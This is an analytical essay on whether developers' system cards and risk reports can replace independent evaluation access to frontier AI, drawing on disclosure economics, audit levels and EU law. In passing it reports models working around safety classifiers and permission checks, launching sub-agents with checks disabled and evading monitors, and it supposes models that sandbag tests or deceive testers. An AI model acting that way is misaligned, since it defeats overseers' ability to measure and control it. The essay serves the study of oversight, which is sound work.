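# Whether Published System Documentation Can Substitute for Independent Evaluation Access to Frontier AI

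## Published documents, access, and the claim that one can replace the other

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, usually publish a document describing what each model can do, how the company tested it for danger and what safeguards surround it. Independent reviewers, meaning the academics, government institutes and non-profits that assess models from outside the developer, can read these documents. Many also want to test the model themselves before its release, look at its internals, read the logs behind the published figures or question the staff who produced them. One reply, the substitution claim, is that the published material already gives reviewers what they need, so access is unnecessary. The claim matters in practice because when a company offers a document and a reviewer calls it inadequate, one of them has to carry the burden of proof.

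### The documents

The most familiar document is the system card, which the developer writes and usually publishes on the day it releases a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, runs to about 210 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same model, with identical weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), but Fable has extra safeguards and is open to general use, while Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. The card covers weapons-related biology and chemistry, hacking, the model's handling of harmful requests, its honesty and its possible welfare, followed by about forty pages of ordinary capability scores. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has a short section in the card and one sentence in the executive summary, which says its findings were consistent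 with Anthropic's.

According to Anthropic, a system card covers one release and how it changes the overall picture of risk, while a risk report covers all the company's models at once and is published on its own schedule. In a risk report, the company states a level of risk and argues for it with evidence. Much of the report concerns the company more than the model. Anthropic's February 2026 report, for example, describes how the company monitors its own staff's use of Claude and protects the model weights from theft. It also has an appendix that the table of contents lists only as redacted. Other developers publish similar material under other names. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed that the model is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to.

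Summarised results of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm, mostly appear in system cards. The summaries give outcomes without the full prompts, transcripts or data. In the September card, Anthropic reports that outside and internal specialists worked with the model on catastrophic weapons scenarios, then scored how much it had helped on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts rated it level with the previous model, and a third gave it 0. The biology experts' median was 2, which on the rubric means that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. It is hard to tell from the ratings and a paragraph or two of comment whether the chemist who gave a 0 had found a real weakness or had a poor session.

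Unlike the other published documents, an audit summary is written by an outside reviewer, who shortens or redacts it for the public. METR (2026) published one in March after reading an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The executive summary appeared on a web page, accompanied by longer documents. In May, METR (2026) did the same for the part of the February risk report that deals with automated research. Because such a summary can rely partly on evidence that its readers will never see, some reviewers add a redaction statement, a public note on whether anything was removed from the report and whether the conclusions depended on it.

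### From two pages to two hundred

This documentation grew out of a much shorter document, the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018; presented at a conference in January 2019) proposed that developers attach a record of one to two pages to each trained model, with nine headings running from basic details and intended use to caveats. Its main concern was unequal error. Commercial face-recognition systems had worked badly for darker-skinned women, and nobody could have learned this from the documentation, so the paper called for results broken down by group. One of its two worked examples is a card for a smile detector, which shows that the model wrongly labels older men as smiling far more often than it does other people. A page or two is enough to document a model with one task and a few error rates.

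Even for models like that, Mitchell and colleagues did not think a model card was enough on its own. They wrote that its usefulness and accuracy depend "on the integrity of the creator(s)", and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, whether deliberate or accidental. They presented the card as one of several tools, which also included third-party auditing and adversarial testing.

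In February 2022, Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues moved from documenting models to documenting systems. Their paper, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, proposed "system cards" that describe how a product's components interact, and their employer, Meta, released a pilot card for the ranking of posts on Instagram. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) argues that a card for an image classifier alone misses most of what matters, because the same classifier may flag harmful content in one product and recommend posts in another. Meta also warned that too much detail could let attackers reverse-engineer a system, a reason developers still give for leaving things out.

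OpenAI took up the form at about the same time. It began previewing its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022 (*DALL·E 2 research preview update*, 2022) and published a summary of risks and mitigations that the *DALL·E 3 System Card* later linked to as a system card. A card for a language model, the *GPT-4 System Card*, followed in March 2023. For that card, OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts to probe early versions of the model and had the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, run a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own. The conclusion was that it probably could not yet do so. OpenAI openly acknowledged that the card was not comprehensive, that its printed examples were "cherry picked", and that its experts mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries, which would have influenced what they looked for.

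These cards have become roughly a hundred times longer, and their subject has changed from error rates to catastrophic risk. *EvalCards*, a 2025 proposal for a new reporting format, criticizes the 2019 model card for having a place for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments. It also finds gaps in three other documentation formats. For now, a reader comparing two developers' cards must first work out whether the companies ran and reported comparable tests.

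### What a reviewer can have beyond the published page

Evaluation access is whatever a reviewer may use to check a claim first-hand. It comes in degrees, and the lowest three levels do not require any use of the model. The first is the published summary. The second is the same document without redactions. Anthropic supplied both the redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so the reviewers could see exactly what would be withheld from the public. The third level adds answers to reviewers' questions. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* included five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and replies to more than two dozen questions.

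Black-box access is the first level that involves the model itself. Strictly, it means only sending inputs and reading outputs. If a model doesn't explain how to culture a pathogen, a tester may not be able to tell whether it is unable to or is refusing. The company can help by supplying a "helpful-only" version, which it has not trained to refuse, and by showing the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought). Developers need helpful-only versions for their own tests too. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for its biology red-teaming because refusals were lowering the scores.

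Then come partial views of the internals, or grey-box access. The most useful is probably the log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose that a model gives some particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A black-box tester will need about 10,000 attempts, on average, to see it once. A tester with log-probabilities can feed in the answer, add up the values for its successive tokens, and read off the chance of that exact wording in a single pass:

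log P(answer | prompt) = Σₜ log P(tokenₜ | prompt, earlier tokens)

The sum covers only one wording, so the tester still has to think of the answer first. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which is further training on the tester's own data. Testers use fine-tuning for elicitation, which means trying to draw out a model's best performance.

White-box access lets a reviewer examine the model's weights and its activations, the numbers the model computes as it runs. The reviewer can look in them for signs of deception, or alter the internal state and see what changes. The last level is embedded work, in which an outsider is based at the company with close to an employee's access, including access to staff.

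A single ladder is a simplification, though, because somebody with full white-box access may know less about how a company monitors its staff than somebody who has read the unredacted risk report. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates model access, model information and time, which vary independently. Model access runs from none, through black-box and grey-box, to white-box. Model information covers training data, the deployed configuration, the company's internal test methods and results, and its safety measures; a company can disclose each of these at a minimal, substantial or comprehensive level. Time is the number of days the evaluators get. The paper combines these into three access levels, each including the one before.

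| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to helpful-only versions and training checkpoints; visible reasoning; safety filters on or off | Topics in and out of the training data; system prompt; assertions about internal results; list, design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control of sampling, the filters' responses | Adds tool and sampling settings; detailed evaluation methods | At least 20 business days |
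| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, custom training objectives, full access to the filters | Adds breakdown of datasets; full internal reports and transcripts; staff access rules | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for step-changes or for cases where the decision to deploy depends on the result. They match the levels to the wording of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and they think companies can already provide AL2.

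The scheme is inconsistent in places. The paper describes AL1 as "minimal information", yet AL1 includes details of the safety filters that the paper elsewhere classes as substantial. It also describes AL1 evaluators as short of time, though they get the same 20 days as evaluators at AL2. Its use of "black-box" is broader than the strict one and includes helpful-only versions and visible reasoning. Practice has often fallen below even AL1. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In that time an evaluator can catch obvious problems, but will struggle to design a new test or repeat one that failed.

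Their finding on trade-offs is the most relevant to the substitution claim. They allow that richer information can partly make up for a short window, because evaluators understand their results sooner, but they conclude that model access, information and time "do not appear to be substitutable". Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave only on a particular input. Black-box testers will find one very hard to detect even with the complete training data and the specification of intended behaviour. If that is right, it would be hard for a published document to replace model access and time, since it offers only information, and usually less of it than AL1 would give. However, they base this conclusion on a reading of the literature and talks with experts, and the paper does not test it experimentally.

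### Where nobody outside can look

The dispute matters less for a model already on sale, because anyone with an account can query it. But safety filters can hide the underlying model's capabilities, usage limits can stop a tester from collecting enough runs for a meaningful statistic, and the general public gets Fable 5.1, not Mythos 5.1. Still, an outsider who doubts a published refusal rate can try some prompts.

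Even this is impossible before release without the company's permission, and that is when the results could still change the decision to release. Internal use is even harder to observe from outside. Anthropic reports in the September card that, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, its monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks and, in very rare cases, launching subordinate agents with those checks disabled. To check that figure, a reviewer would need the logs and the rule for counting instances, and would also want to know what went unmonitored.

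Some claims are not about a model's outputs, so nobody could establish or refute them by querying it. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 falls short of its threshold for automated research partly because the company has not observed AI doubling the pace of its own progress over a sustained period. The evidence for this is in research records and in what the people doing the work know. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the government on technology policy, addresses this kind of material in *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024). It says evaluators sometimes need data, code and models, and may also need to know how a company makes decisions about design, testing and deployment. Respondents to the agency's consultation called the lack of access to system components one of the main barriers to accountability.

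### The case for relying on documents

Several arguments support the substitution claim. A published system card is available to everyone at once, including a virologist in Nairobi or a hostile journalist, whereas a company can admit only a few outside teams to its systems, and these will mostly be people it already knows. Publishing takes the company little extra work beyond the writing, because it has to run the tests anyway. It also doesn't expose the model's weights, and the company can remove hazardous detail first.

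Documents can also reveal more than sceptics might expect. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's 186-page report of August 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he was wrong to be sceptical of the exercise. He writes that Anthropic revealed a lot of new information it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming, but his praise depends on the company "not silently omitting the worst of it". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which took its headline from the same report, also notes that the public version leaves out one incident.

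Some flaws in a test are easier to find by reading its design than by running it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, distinguishes re-running a company's tests from reviewing their design. A reviewer who reads the design of a hacking test can ask whether it measures real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving. If it measures only puzzle-solving, re-running it would produce the same misleading score. The Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) therefore suggests that targeted confirmation of a developer's work may be enough for models far from dangerous thresholds. This is a stronger argument for reviewing documents in general than for relying on published ones, because the reviews it describes draw on test specifications and scoring rubrics that a system card may well omit.

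Access, by contrast, is expensive and carries risks of its own. Charnock and colleagues, who favour expanding it, give a fairly full list:

- An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and probe its filters learns how to defeat them, and a leak of those notes would help attackers. A malicious evaluator could put a helpful-only model straight to work on a cyberattack.
- Log-probabilities can expose a model's size and architecture. With activations and gradients, an evaluator might reconstruct some of its internal parameters.
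- Reviewers who work for several developers may carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.
- Somebody at the company has to set up the safeguards and supervise the visit. Few staff have done it before, and those who have are busy. A 20-day window can hold up a release, or the model may change so much in the meantime that the evaluators end up having tested a different one.

Developers can reduce these risks by letting evaluators run white-box tools through an interface without giving them the weights, issuing accounts that expire, logging every file opened, or confining sensitive reading to a room on site. Other industries do much of this routinely, and Charnock and colleagues judge that the problems can "likely" be mitigated. Their judgement is better supported for the lower levels of access than for the top one, because they report that no external evaluator has yet piloted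 white-box access on a closed frontier model. The Frontier Model Forum is more cautious, saying that assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary and should first show that they can protect it.

Advocates of access respond that a document contains only what its author looked for, found and chose to include, so readers can check its argument but not the underlying facts. Readers can't tell from the document whether a test was weak, a log was missing, or nobody tried hard enough to elicit a capability. On this view, reviewers need direct access to the model and records, especially where the risks are most serious and the least information is public.

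## What a document written by the developer can and cannot establish

Whether a reader can rely on a developer's document depends a good deal on what the document claims. System cards and risk reports make roughly four kinds of safety claims: that the company did something, that a test gave a certain score, that the model lacks a dangerous capability, and that a safeguard would hold under attack. These claims need different evidence, and a company can include much more of that evidence in a document for some claims than for others.

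### Four kinds of claim

Anthropic's description of how it monitors its own staff's use of Claude is a claim about conduct. A review of conduct naturally starts with a written account from the people who did the work. An example in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), a paper on what access auditors need, suggests how useful such an account can be. Around 2017, part of Facebook's post-ranking system gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic material. Facebook did not notice the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Anyone who had read a description of the ranking objective could have asked about the weighting much earlier. But a description does not establish whether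 staff acted as described. To find that out, a reviewer needs logs, decision records and interviews, and a fresh test of the model would not help.

Test scores are the easiest claims to document well. Suppose a company reports that its model solved 43 of 100 hacking tasks. If it also publishes the tasks, the prompts, the number of attempts, the tools available and the scoring rule, outsiders can re-run the test once the model is on sale, and they will probably catch a false figure. If it publishes only the 43, readers don't know what the number measures. Even a correct score applies only to the configuration that was tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by researchers from more than two dozen organisations, points out that a new tool, a looser filter or a different safety classifier can change how a system behaves even if the underlying model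 stays the same. To find out whether the score still applies, a reviewer has to test the system that customers are using.

It is much harder to document that a capability is absent. Cen and Alur's notation helps to explain why. They write f for the model, x for an input and g(f) for the property under audit, and the model complies if g(f) ≤ 0. A fairness rule that limits the gap between two groups' average results to η looks like this:

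g(f) = |E[f(x) | group 1] − E[f(x) | group 2]| − η

A limit on the worst harm the model can do looks like this, where S is the set of inputs that matter and ℓ measures the harm in an output:

g(f) = max over x in S of ℓ(f(x), x) − η

A few thousand randomly chosen inputs are enough to estimate the averages in the fairness rule quite well, but they may all miss the one prompt that produces the maximum that the harm limit concerns. A claim that a model can't do something has the same problem. A single success refutes it, and failed attempts support it only to the extent that the testers tried the prompts, tools and fine-tuning that a determined user would try. The document should describe that effort in detail, but its readers still can't tell whether a better tester would have succeeded. The claim therefore needs a new attempt, preferably by someone with different ideas.

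A claim that a safeguard would hold is also a claim about a maximum, in this case the most an attacker could achieve by choosing inputs after studying the defence. A company can list the attacks that failed, but attackers will invent others, and the more precisely the company describes its defences, the more it helps them. Brundage and colleagues draw a similar lesson from penetration testing, in which companies hire people to break into their systems: the testers look for unexpected failures and combine small weaknesses, which a checklist of documented requirements would not reveal. Testing a safeguard claim therefore requires actually attacking the safeguard, and attacking it again after any substantial change.

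Even detailed documentation of how a company built a model doesn't establish how the finished model behaves. Cen and Alur consider three kinds of material a company could disclose: the training data, the training procedure, and what they call the model skeleton, meaning the architecture and the way the system's parts connect, without the weights. All three allow useful sanity checks. For example, when X, formerly Twitter, released the skeleton of its recommendation system, the public could see that about half of a user's feed comes from accounts the user doesn't follow. But the same data, procedure or skeleton can produce many different models, which may differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. Cen and Alur conclude that auditors need at least black-box access to the trained model, and compare it to crash-testing a car. They also say that this access can't show what the developers intended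 or whether they followed good practice.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can see a model's internals can mount stronger attacks, and that those who can see documentation, code and internal findings can design more targeted tests. They also conclude that properly interpreting an audit's results requires knowing the auditor's access and methods. The benefit of deeper access seems to vary with the task, and Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) find in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that more data or computing power can sometimes make up for a lack of access.

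### Why silence should count against the discloser

The objection that readers see only what the company chose to include resembles a problem economists have studied since the early 1980s, in which a seller knows how good a product is and a buyer doesn't. Their first results were surprisingly optimistic about how much the buyer could learn from what the seller chose to disclose.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box can hold from 0 to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may withhold information but may not lie. If it says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If it says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. Since buyers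 assume the worst that is consistent with the statement, the seller does best to give the exact number. Grossman shows that this holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the customer again and so has the most reason to mislead.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves much the same thing in a few lines. Let θ be the product's quality, x the seller's evidence and r(x) what the seller reports. The seller could always show everything, so it will only send a report that leaves the buyer's estimate at least as high:

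E[θ | r(x)] ≥ E[θ | x], for every x

A rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so both sides of this inequality average E[θ]. If no seller is valued below what its evidence warrants, and the average is right, then no seller can be valued above it either. The buyer therefore learns as much about quality from every report as from full disclosure. Economists call this process unravelling. The best sellers reveal their quality first, which gives the best of the rest a reason to do the same, and so on down to the worst.

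For a system card, this would mean that readers should treat a missing result as a bad one. If the company runs five standard biology tests and reports four, readers should assume that the fifth result was the worst one consistent with the rest of the card. If readers were suspicious enough and the company knew it, nobody would need access or a law requiring disclosure.

This reasoning holds only if somebody can check the statements afterwards, though. Grossman contrasts a doctor's class rank or number of malpractice suits, which are easy to verify, with the boast "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". A sentence calling a model's safeguards robust is closer to the boast. Readers also need a definite worst case to assume, such as the empty box, and it isn't obvious what that would be for the risks of a frontier model. Most importantly, buyers must know that the seller has counted the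 apples.

### When readers don't know which tests the company ran

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to review only k of the seller's N pieces of evidence. The seller shows the k best, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst of those. This inference still works tolerably well, but only because the buyer knows N. Milgrom mentions the case in which the buyer can't verify how much evidence the seller has, and calls it promising, but does not explore it. Readers of system cards are usually in that position, because they can't tell whether three good results came from three tests or thirty.

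Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price but not change the firm's future earnings. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2016), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, describe Dye's finding that senders reveal good news and suppress bad news. They explain the mechanism with a seller who tests a product before sale. The test usually reveals the true quality but is occasionally inconclusive. A seller with a good result announces it, while one with a bad result stays silent and so looks the same as one whose test was inconclusive. Buyers can't treat silence as an admission of a bad result, because some silent sellers really don't know the quality. They settle on an estimate in between, and so overvalue the bad product. Hummel and colleagues prove that full disclosure is never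 an equilibrium once the audience is unsure what the sender knows. Asking the seller whether the test was conclusive doesn't help, since nobody can check the answer.

A company that says nothing about a dangerous capability may have tested for it and found a problem. It may also have started a test that failed partway through, or never thought to run one. Or it may have an innocent reason to withhold what it found. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, attributes managers' selective disclosure to proprietary information, meaning information whose release could itself affect the firm's earnings. AI developers have trade secrets of this kind, and they also hold details about weapons that would be dangerous to publish. A redacted appendix may therefore hide an embarrassing result or a dangerous protocol. Readers who treat every omission as an admission will often be unfair,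 but a company that knows readers never do so can leave out whatever it likes.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. They are illustrative, and nobody knows the true values for any real developer. Take 1,000 models about to go on sale, of which 200 (20%) have some dangerous capability and 800 don't. The developer's test catches 60% of the capable models, so it flags 120 and misses 80. It also raises a false alarm on 5% of the harmless ones, flagging 40 and clearing 760. If the developer reports honestly, the models with a negative report are the 80 it missed and the 760 it rightly cleared, and the chance that one of them is dangerous is

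80 / (80 + 760) = 9.5%

Now suppose that half of all positive results never reach the published document. Sixty capable models and 20 harmless ones that the test had flagged join the pool of models with "no concern", and the chance rises to

(80 + 60) / (80 + 60 + 760 + 20) = 140 / 920 = 15.2%

An outside team then tests the models in this pool. Its test catches 90% of capable models, also has a 5% false-alarm rate, and makes its errors independently of the developer's. Of the 140 capable models it misses 14, and of the 780 harmless ones it clears 741, which leaves

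14 / (14 + 741) = 1.9%

| What the reader has | Dangerous models left | Harmless models left | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Honest negative report | 80 | 760 | 9.5% |
| "No concern", with half of positives unreported | 140 | 780 | 15.2% |
| The same, plus a negative outside test | 14 | 741 | 1.9% |

Half of the positive test results could be missing from a developer's document without anyone having acted in bad faith. Cen and Alur warn that running many tests on the same system causes statistical problems. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a company that runs 20 independent tests on a harmless model has a 64% chance of at least one alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). Staff who are used to explaining away false alarms may well do the same with a real one.

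Withholding some positive results does not make the ones a company reports less reliable. If the company publishes all of them, 120 of the 160 flagged models are dangerous, or 75%. If it publishes half, 60 of 80 are dangerous, which is also 75%. Readers can therefore take a developer's bad news more or less at face value, including OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors.

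The outside test helps most when the two teams miss different models. The 140 dangerous models left in the pool consist of 60 that the developer's test caught but the document omitted, and 80 that the test missed. If the outside team uses the same kinds of prompt and gives up at about the same point, it might catch 90% of the 60, leaving 6, but only half of the 80, leaving 40. The chance that a remaining model is dangerous is then 46 / (46 + 741), or 5.8%. If the outside team catches none of the 80, the chance is 86 / (86 + 741), or 10.4%, and the team has found only models that the developer's test had already caught. Its test no longer catches 90% of dangerous models, though the team may believe it does. A model that deliberately underperformed whenever it detected a test could fool both teams in this way. When a developer claims that a dangerous capability is absent, it therefore matters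 how much the outside team's methods differ from the developer's, as well as whether the team is independent.

### The presumption a reader starts from

Whether a remaining risk of 15% counts as reassuring depends on who has to prove what. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the null hypothesis is whatever the auditor will go on believing unless the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. An auditor can presume that the model complies:

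H₀: g(f) ≤ 0, against H₁: g(f) > 0

An auditor who presumes compliance must find enough evidence to show a violation, and the company has no reason to supply any. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the company must produce the evidence and gains by being open. In the worked example, a reviewer who had to prove danger from the published document would fail, because 85% of the models with such a document are harmless. If the company had to show that the risk was below, say, 5%, even an honest company would fail with its document alone, but it would succeed once it added the independent test.

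Cen and Alur's main case is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. Its rules require enough data for the audit to be "statistically significant" but do not state the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that the tool is fair, an employer does best to supply as little data as possible. No amount of data could then produce a significant result that the tool is fair, even if it is perfectly fair, because a statistical test can reject a null hypothesis but never confirm one. The phrase "we found no evidence of" some capability, common in safety reports, has the same weakness, because the test may have been too small or too insensitive to find any.

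This fits the disclosure theory closely, because unravelling depends on buyers who assume the worst, and an auditor who presumes compliance does not. Cen and Alur want the presumption to vary with the context rather than always be one of noncompliance, and they mention an excessive burden on the auditor as a reason to shift it.

### Why more transparency may not close the gap

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency cannot by itself give people well-founded trust in frontier systems. Even a willing company could not safely publish everything, and many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They write that public information rarely makes clear under what conditions a company ran a test, whether the results generalise, or whether the company softened or withheld unfavourable findings. They also note that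 companies "grading their own homework" have a poor record in other industries. One example is the Boeing 737 MAX, where they say commercial pressure overrode safety concerns under a system of excessive self-certification.

Brundage and colleagues expect AI systems to become harder to assess from outside the company. Companies may keep dangerous systems for internal use or for selected customers, so that tests of the public product reveal less. As criminals and governments misuse models, developers may publish less about the risks. Systems made of several interacting models will be harder to understand from their outputs, and more capable models may deceive their testers. Brundage and colleagues also warn of "abstraction errors", in which a finding is correct about the thing examined but misleading about the company. For example, a favourable finding on a flagship model can be accurate while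 a riskier internal model goes unexamined. Similarly, strong protection on the public service does not prevent misuse if thieves can copy the weights from a poorly guarded training cluster and run them without safeguards.

As a remedy, they propose letting independent auditors see the confidential material and publish conclusions that others can use. Because audits vary widely in depth, they also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so readers know how far to trust the result.

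| Level | Typical time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model, safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
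| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, unredacted safety arguments, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; practice that departs from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
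| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. In January 2026 they considered AAL-4 not yet feasible, but guessed that AAL-2 would be practicable by the middle of the year and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

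The levels are useful partly because they show how limited an audit can be. The proposal classes METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report as one of the first AAL-1 audits, and at that level auditors take the company's statements "largely at face value". An AAL-1 audit can test an absence claim, at least against standard methods, but is much less able to test a claim about conduct. Readers therefore can't learn much from an auditor's signature on a risk report until they know the level. Several of the proposal's contributors also have a stake in it, because they work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research. Brundage's own organisation, AVERI, is among those promoting them. The argument about confidentiality doesn't depend on who makes it, but readers may want to treat the forecasts of demand and feasibility with more caution.

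Brundage and colleagues also apply the reasoning of Grossman's sceptical buyer, but more narrowly. They want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards already allow, with a fair process for settling disputes. This avoids much of the difficulty that Dye identified. An auditor who is refused a particular log knows that the company understood the request, but readers who find a gap in a published document can't tell whether the company knew they wanted the missing information.

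### What a better document could do

The worked example also provides a good argument for documents, because the arithmetic does not depend on who ran the test. If the developer's own test caught 90% of capable models and the developer reported every result, a negative report would leave a risk of 20 / (20 + 760), or 2.6%, the same as the outside test would give if it were the only evidence. The developer knows its model best and has the most computing power, so it could well run the better test. Readers lack grounds for believing that the test was that good and the reporting that complete, but a developer can supply some of them in writing.

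A developer could publish its list of tests before running them and say which results would be concerning. Readers would then know how many results to expect (N in Milgrom's model) and would treat a missing result as a bad one. The developer could also replace "our safeguards are robust" with a claim that outsiders might later prove false, such as how many hours a team of a stated size spent attacking the filters, with what tools, and how often it succeeded. After release, anyone with an account can check some of these claims, and a company that expects this has a reason to be accurate.

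Penalties for misstatement would do more. Both economic models assume there is no lying, and Milgrom mentions truth-in-advertising laws as one possible reason. In the worked example, suppose the threat of a fine or lawsuit cut the share of unreported positives from 50% to 10%. The "no concern" pool would then hold 92 dangerous models and 764 harmless ones, and the risk would fall from 15.2% to 10.7%. This gain requires no access, although somebody would need the power to open the company's records when they suspected a breach.

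Even the most severe penalty could not push the risk below the 9.5% of an honest report, because it does nothing about the 80 capable models that the developer's test missed. It might also discourage thorough testing, since a company that never runs the difficult test has no alarming result to report. Requiring companies to list what they had not tested would help with this. Better elicitation would also help, but readers would have to judge its quality from the company's description of it.

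Grossman suggests that when nobody can check a quality even after the sale, the seller can offer a warranty against something everyone can observe. A buyer can't inspect how well a factory built a car, but can tell when it breaks down, and can infer poor quality if the maker refuses to cover breakdowns. An AI developer could similarly accept liability for specified harms, which would give it a reason to test thoroughly. This seems promising for ordinary failures, such as a coding agent deleting a customer's files. It would work less well if a model helped somebody make a weapon, because investigators might never trace the help back to the model and the damage could exceed what the company could pay.

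## Legal rules on who must show that documents are not enough

Cen and Alur's question about who has to prove what in an audit is an old one in law. Courts and regulators often deal with people who want an original, such as a file, a program or a witness statement, and holders who offer a summary or some other lesser source instead. Here, "substitute-access rule" means any rule that settles such a dispute. The term is not an established doctrine, and the rules it covers come from areas of law with little else in common. They are comparable because each requires someone to prove, to some standard, that the substitute is adequate or inadequate, using whatever that person can already see.

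### When the person asking must show the need

Article 74(13) of the EU's AI Act is close to a pure documents-first rule. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which national market surveillance authorities supervise. To get such a system's source code, an authority must make a reasoned request and must need the code to assess whether the system complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It must also have exhausted the tests and audits that it can base on the provider's data and documentation, or have found them insufficient. The European Commission's *Article 74* page, which has the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, shows no amendment to this paragraph.

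Because of the "or" in the second condition, an authority that has run every check the documents allow can move on to the code without proving that those checks gave a wrong answer. Before then, Article 74(12) already entitles it to full access to the provider's documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as its work requires. The documents it must check first are therefore the company's internal files, which go far beyond a system card. For a large neural network, though, source code may be the wrong thing to request. The code determines how the company trains and runs the model, but most of what the model has learned is in its weights, which Article 74(13) does not mention.

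General-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers build, come under Articles 91 and 92, which the Commission enforces through its AI Office. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can demand the technical documentation that providers must draw up, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must specify what it wants, and it can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can then evaluate the model itself if that information is "insufficient", a term the article does not define. The Commission must give reasons when it requests access, but it does not have to persuade a court or the company first that the documents are insufficient.

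Under Article 92, the AI Office must find the documents insufficient before it evaluates a model to check compliance, but not before it evaluates one to investigate Union-wide risks. It can do the second only for models with systemic risk, the category meant for the most capable models, and particularly after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its testing and safeguards, but doesn't have to.

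*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on August 10, sets out what such access can include, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Evaluators may get the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and modify the model's state during use. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider must make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation, and the Commission can require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

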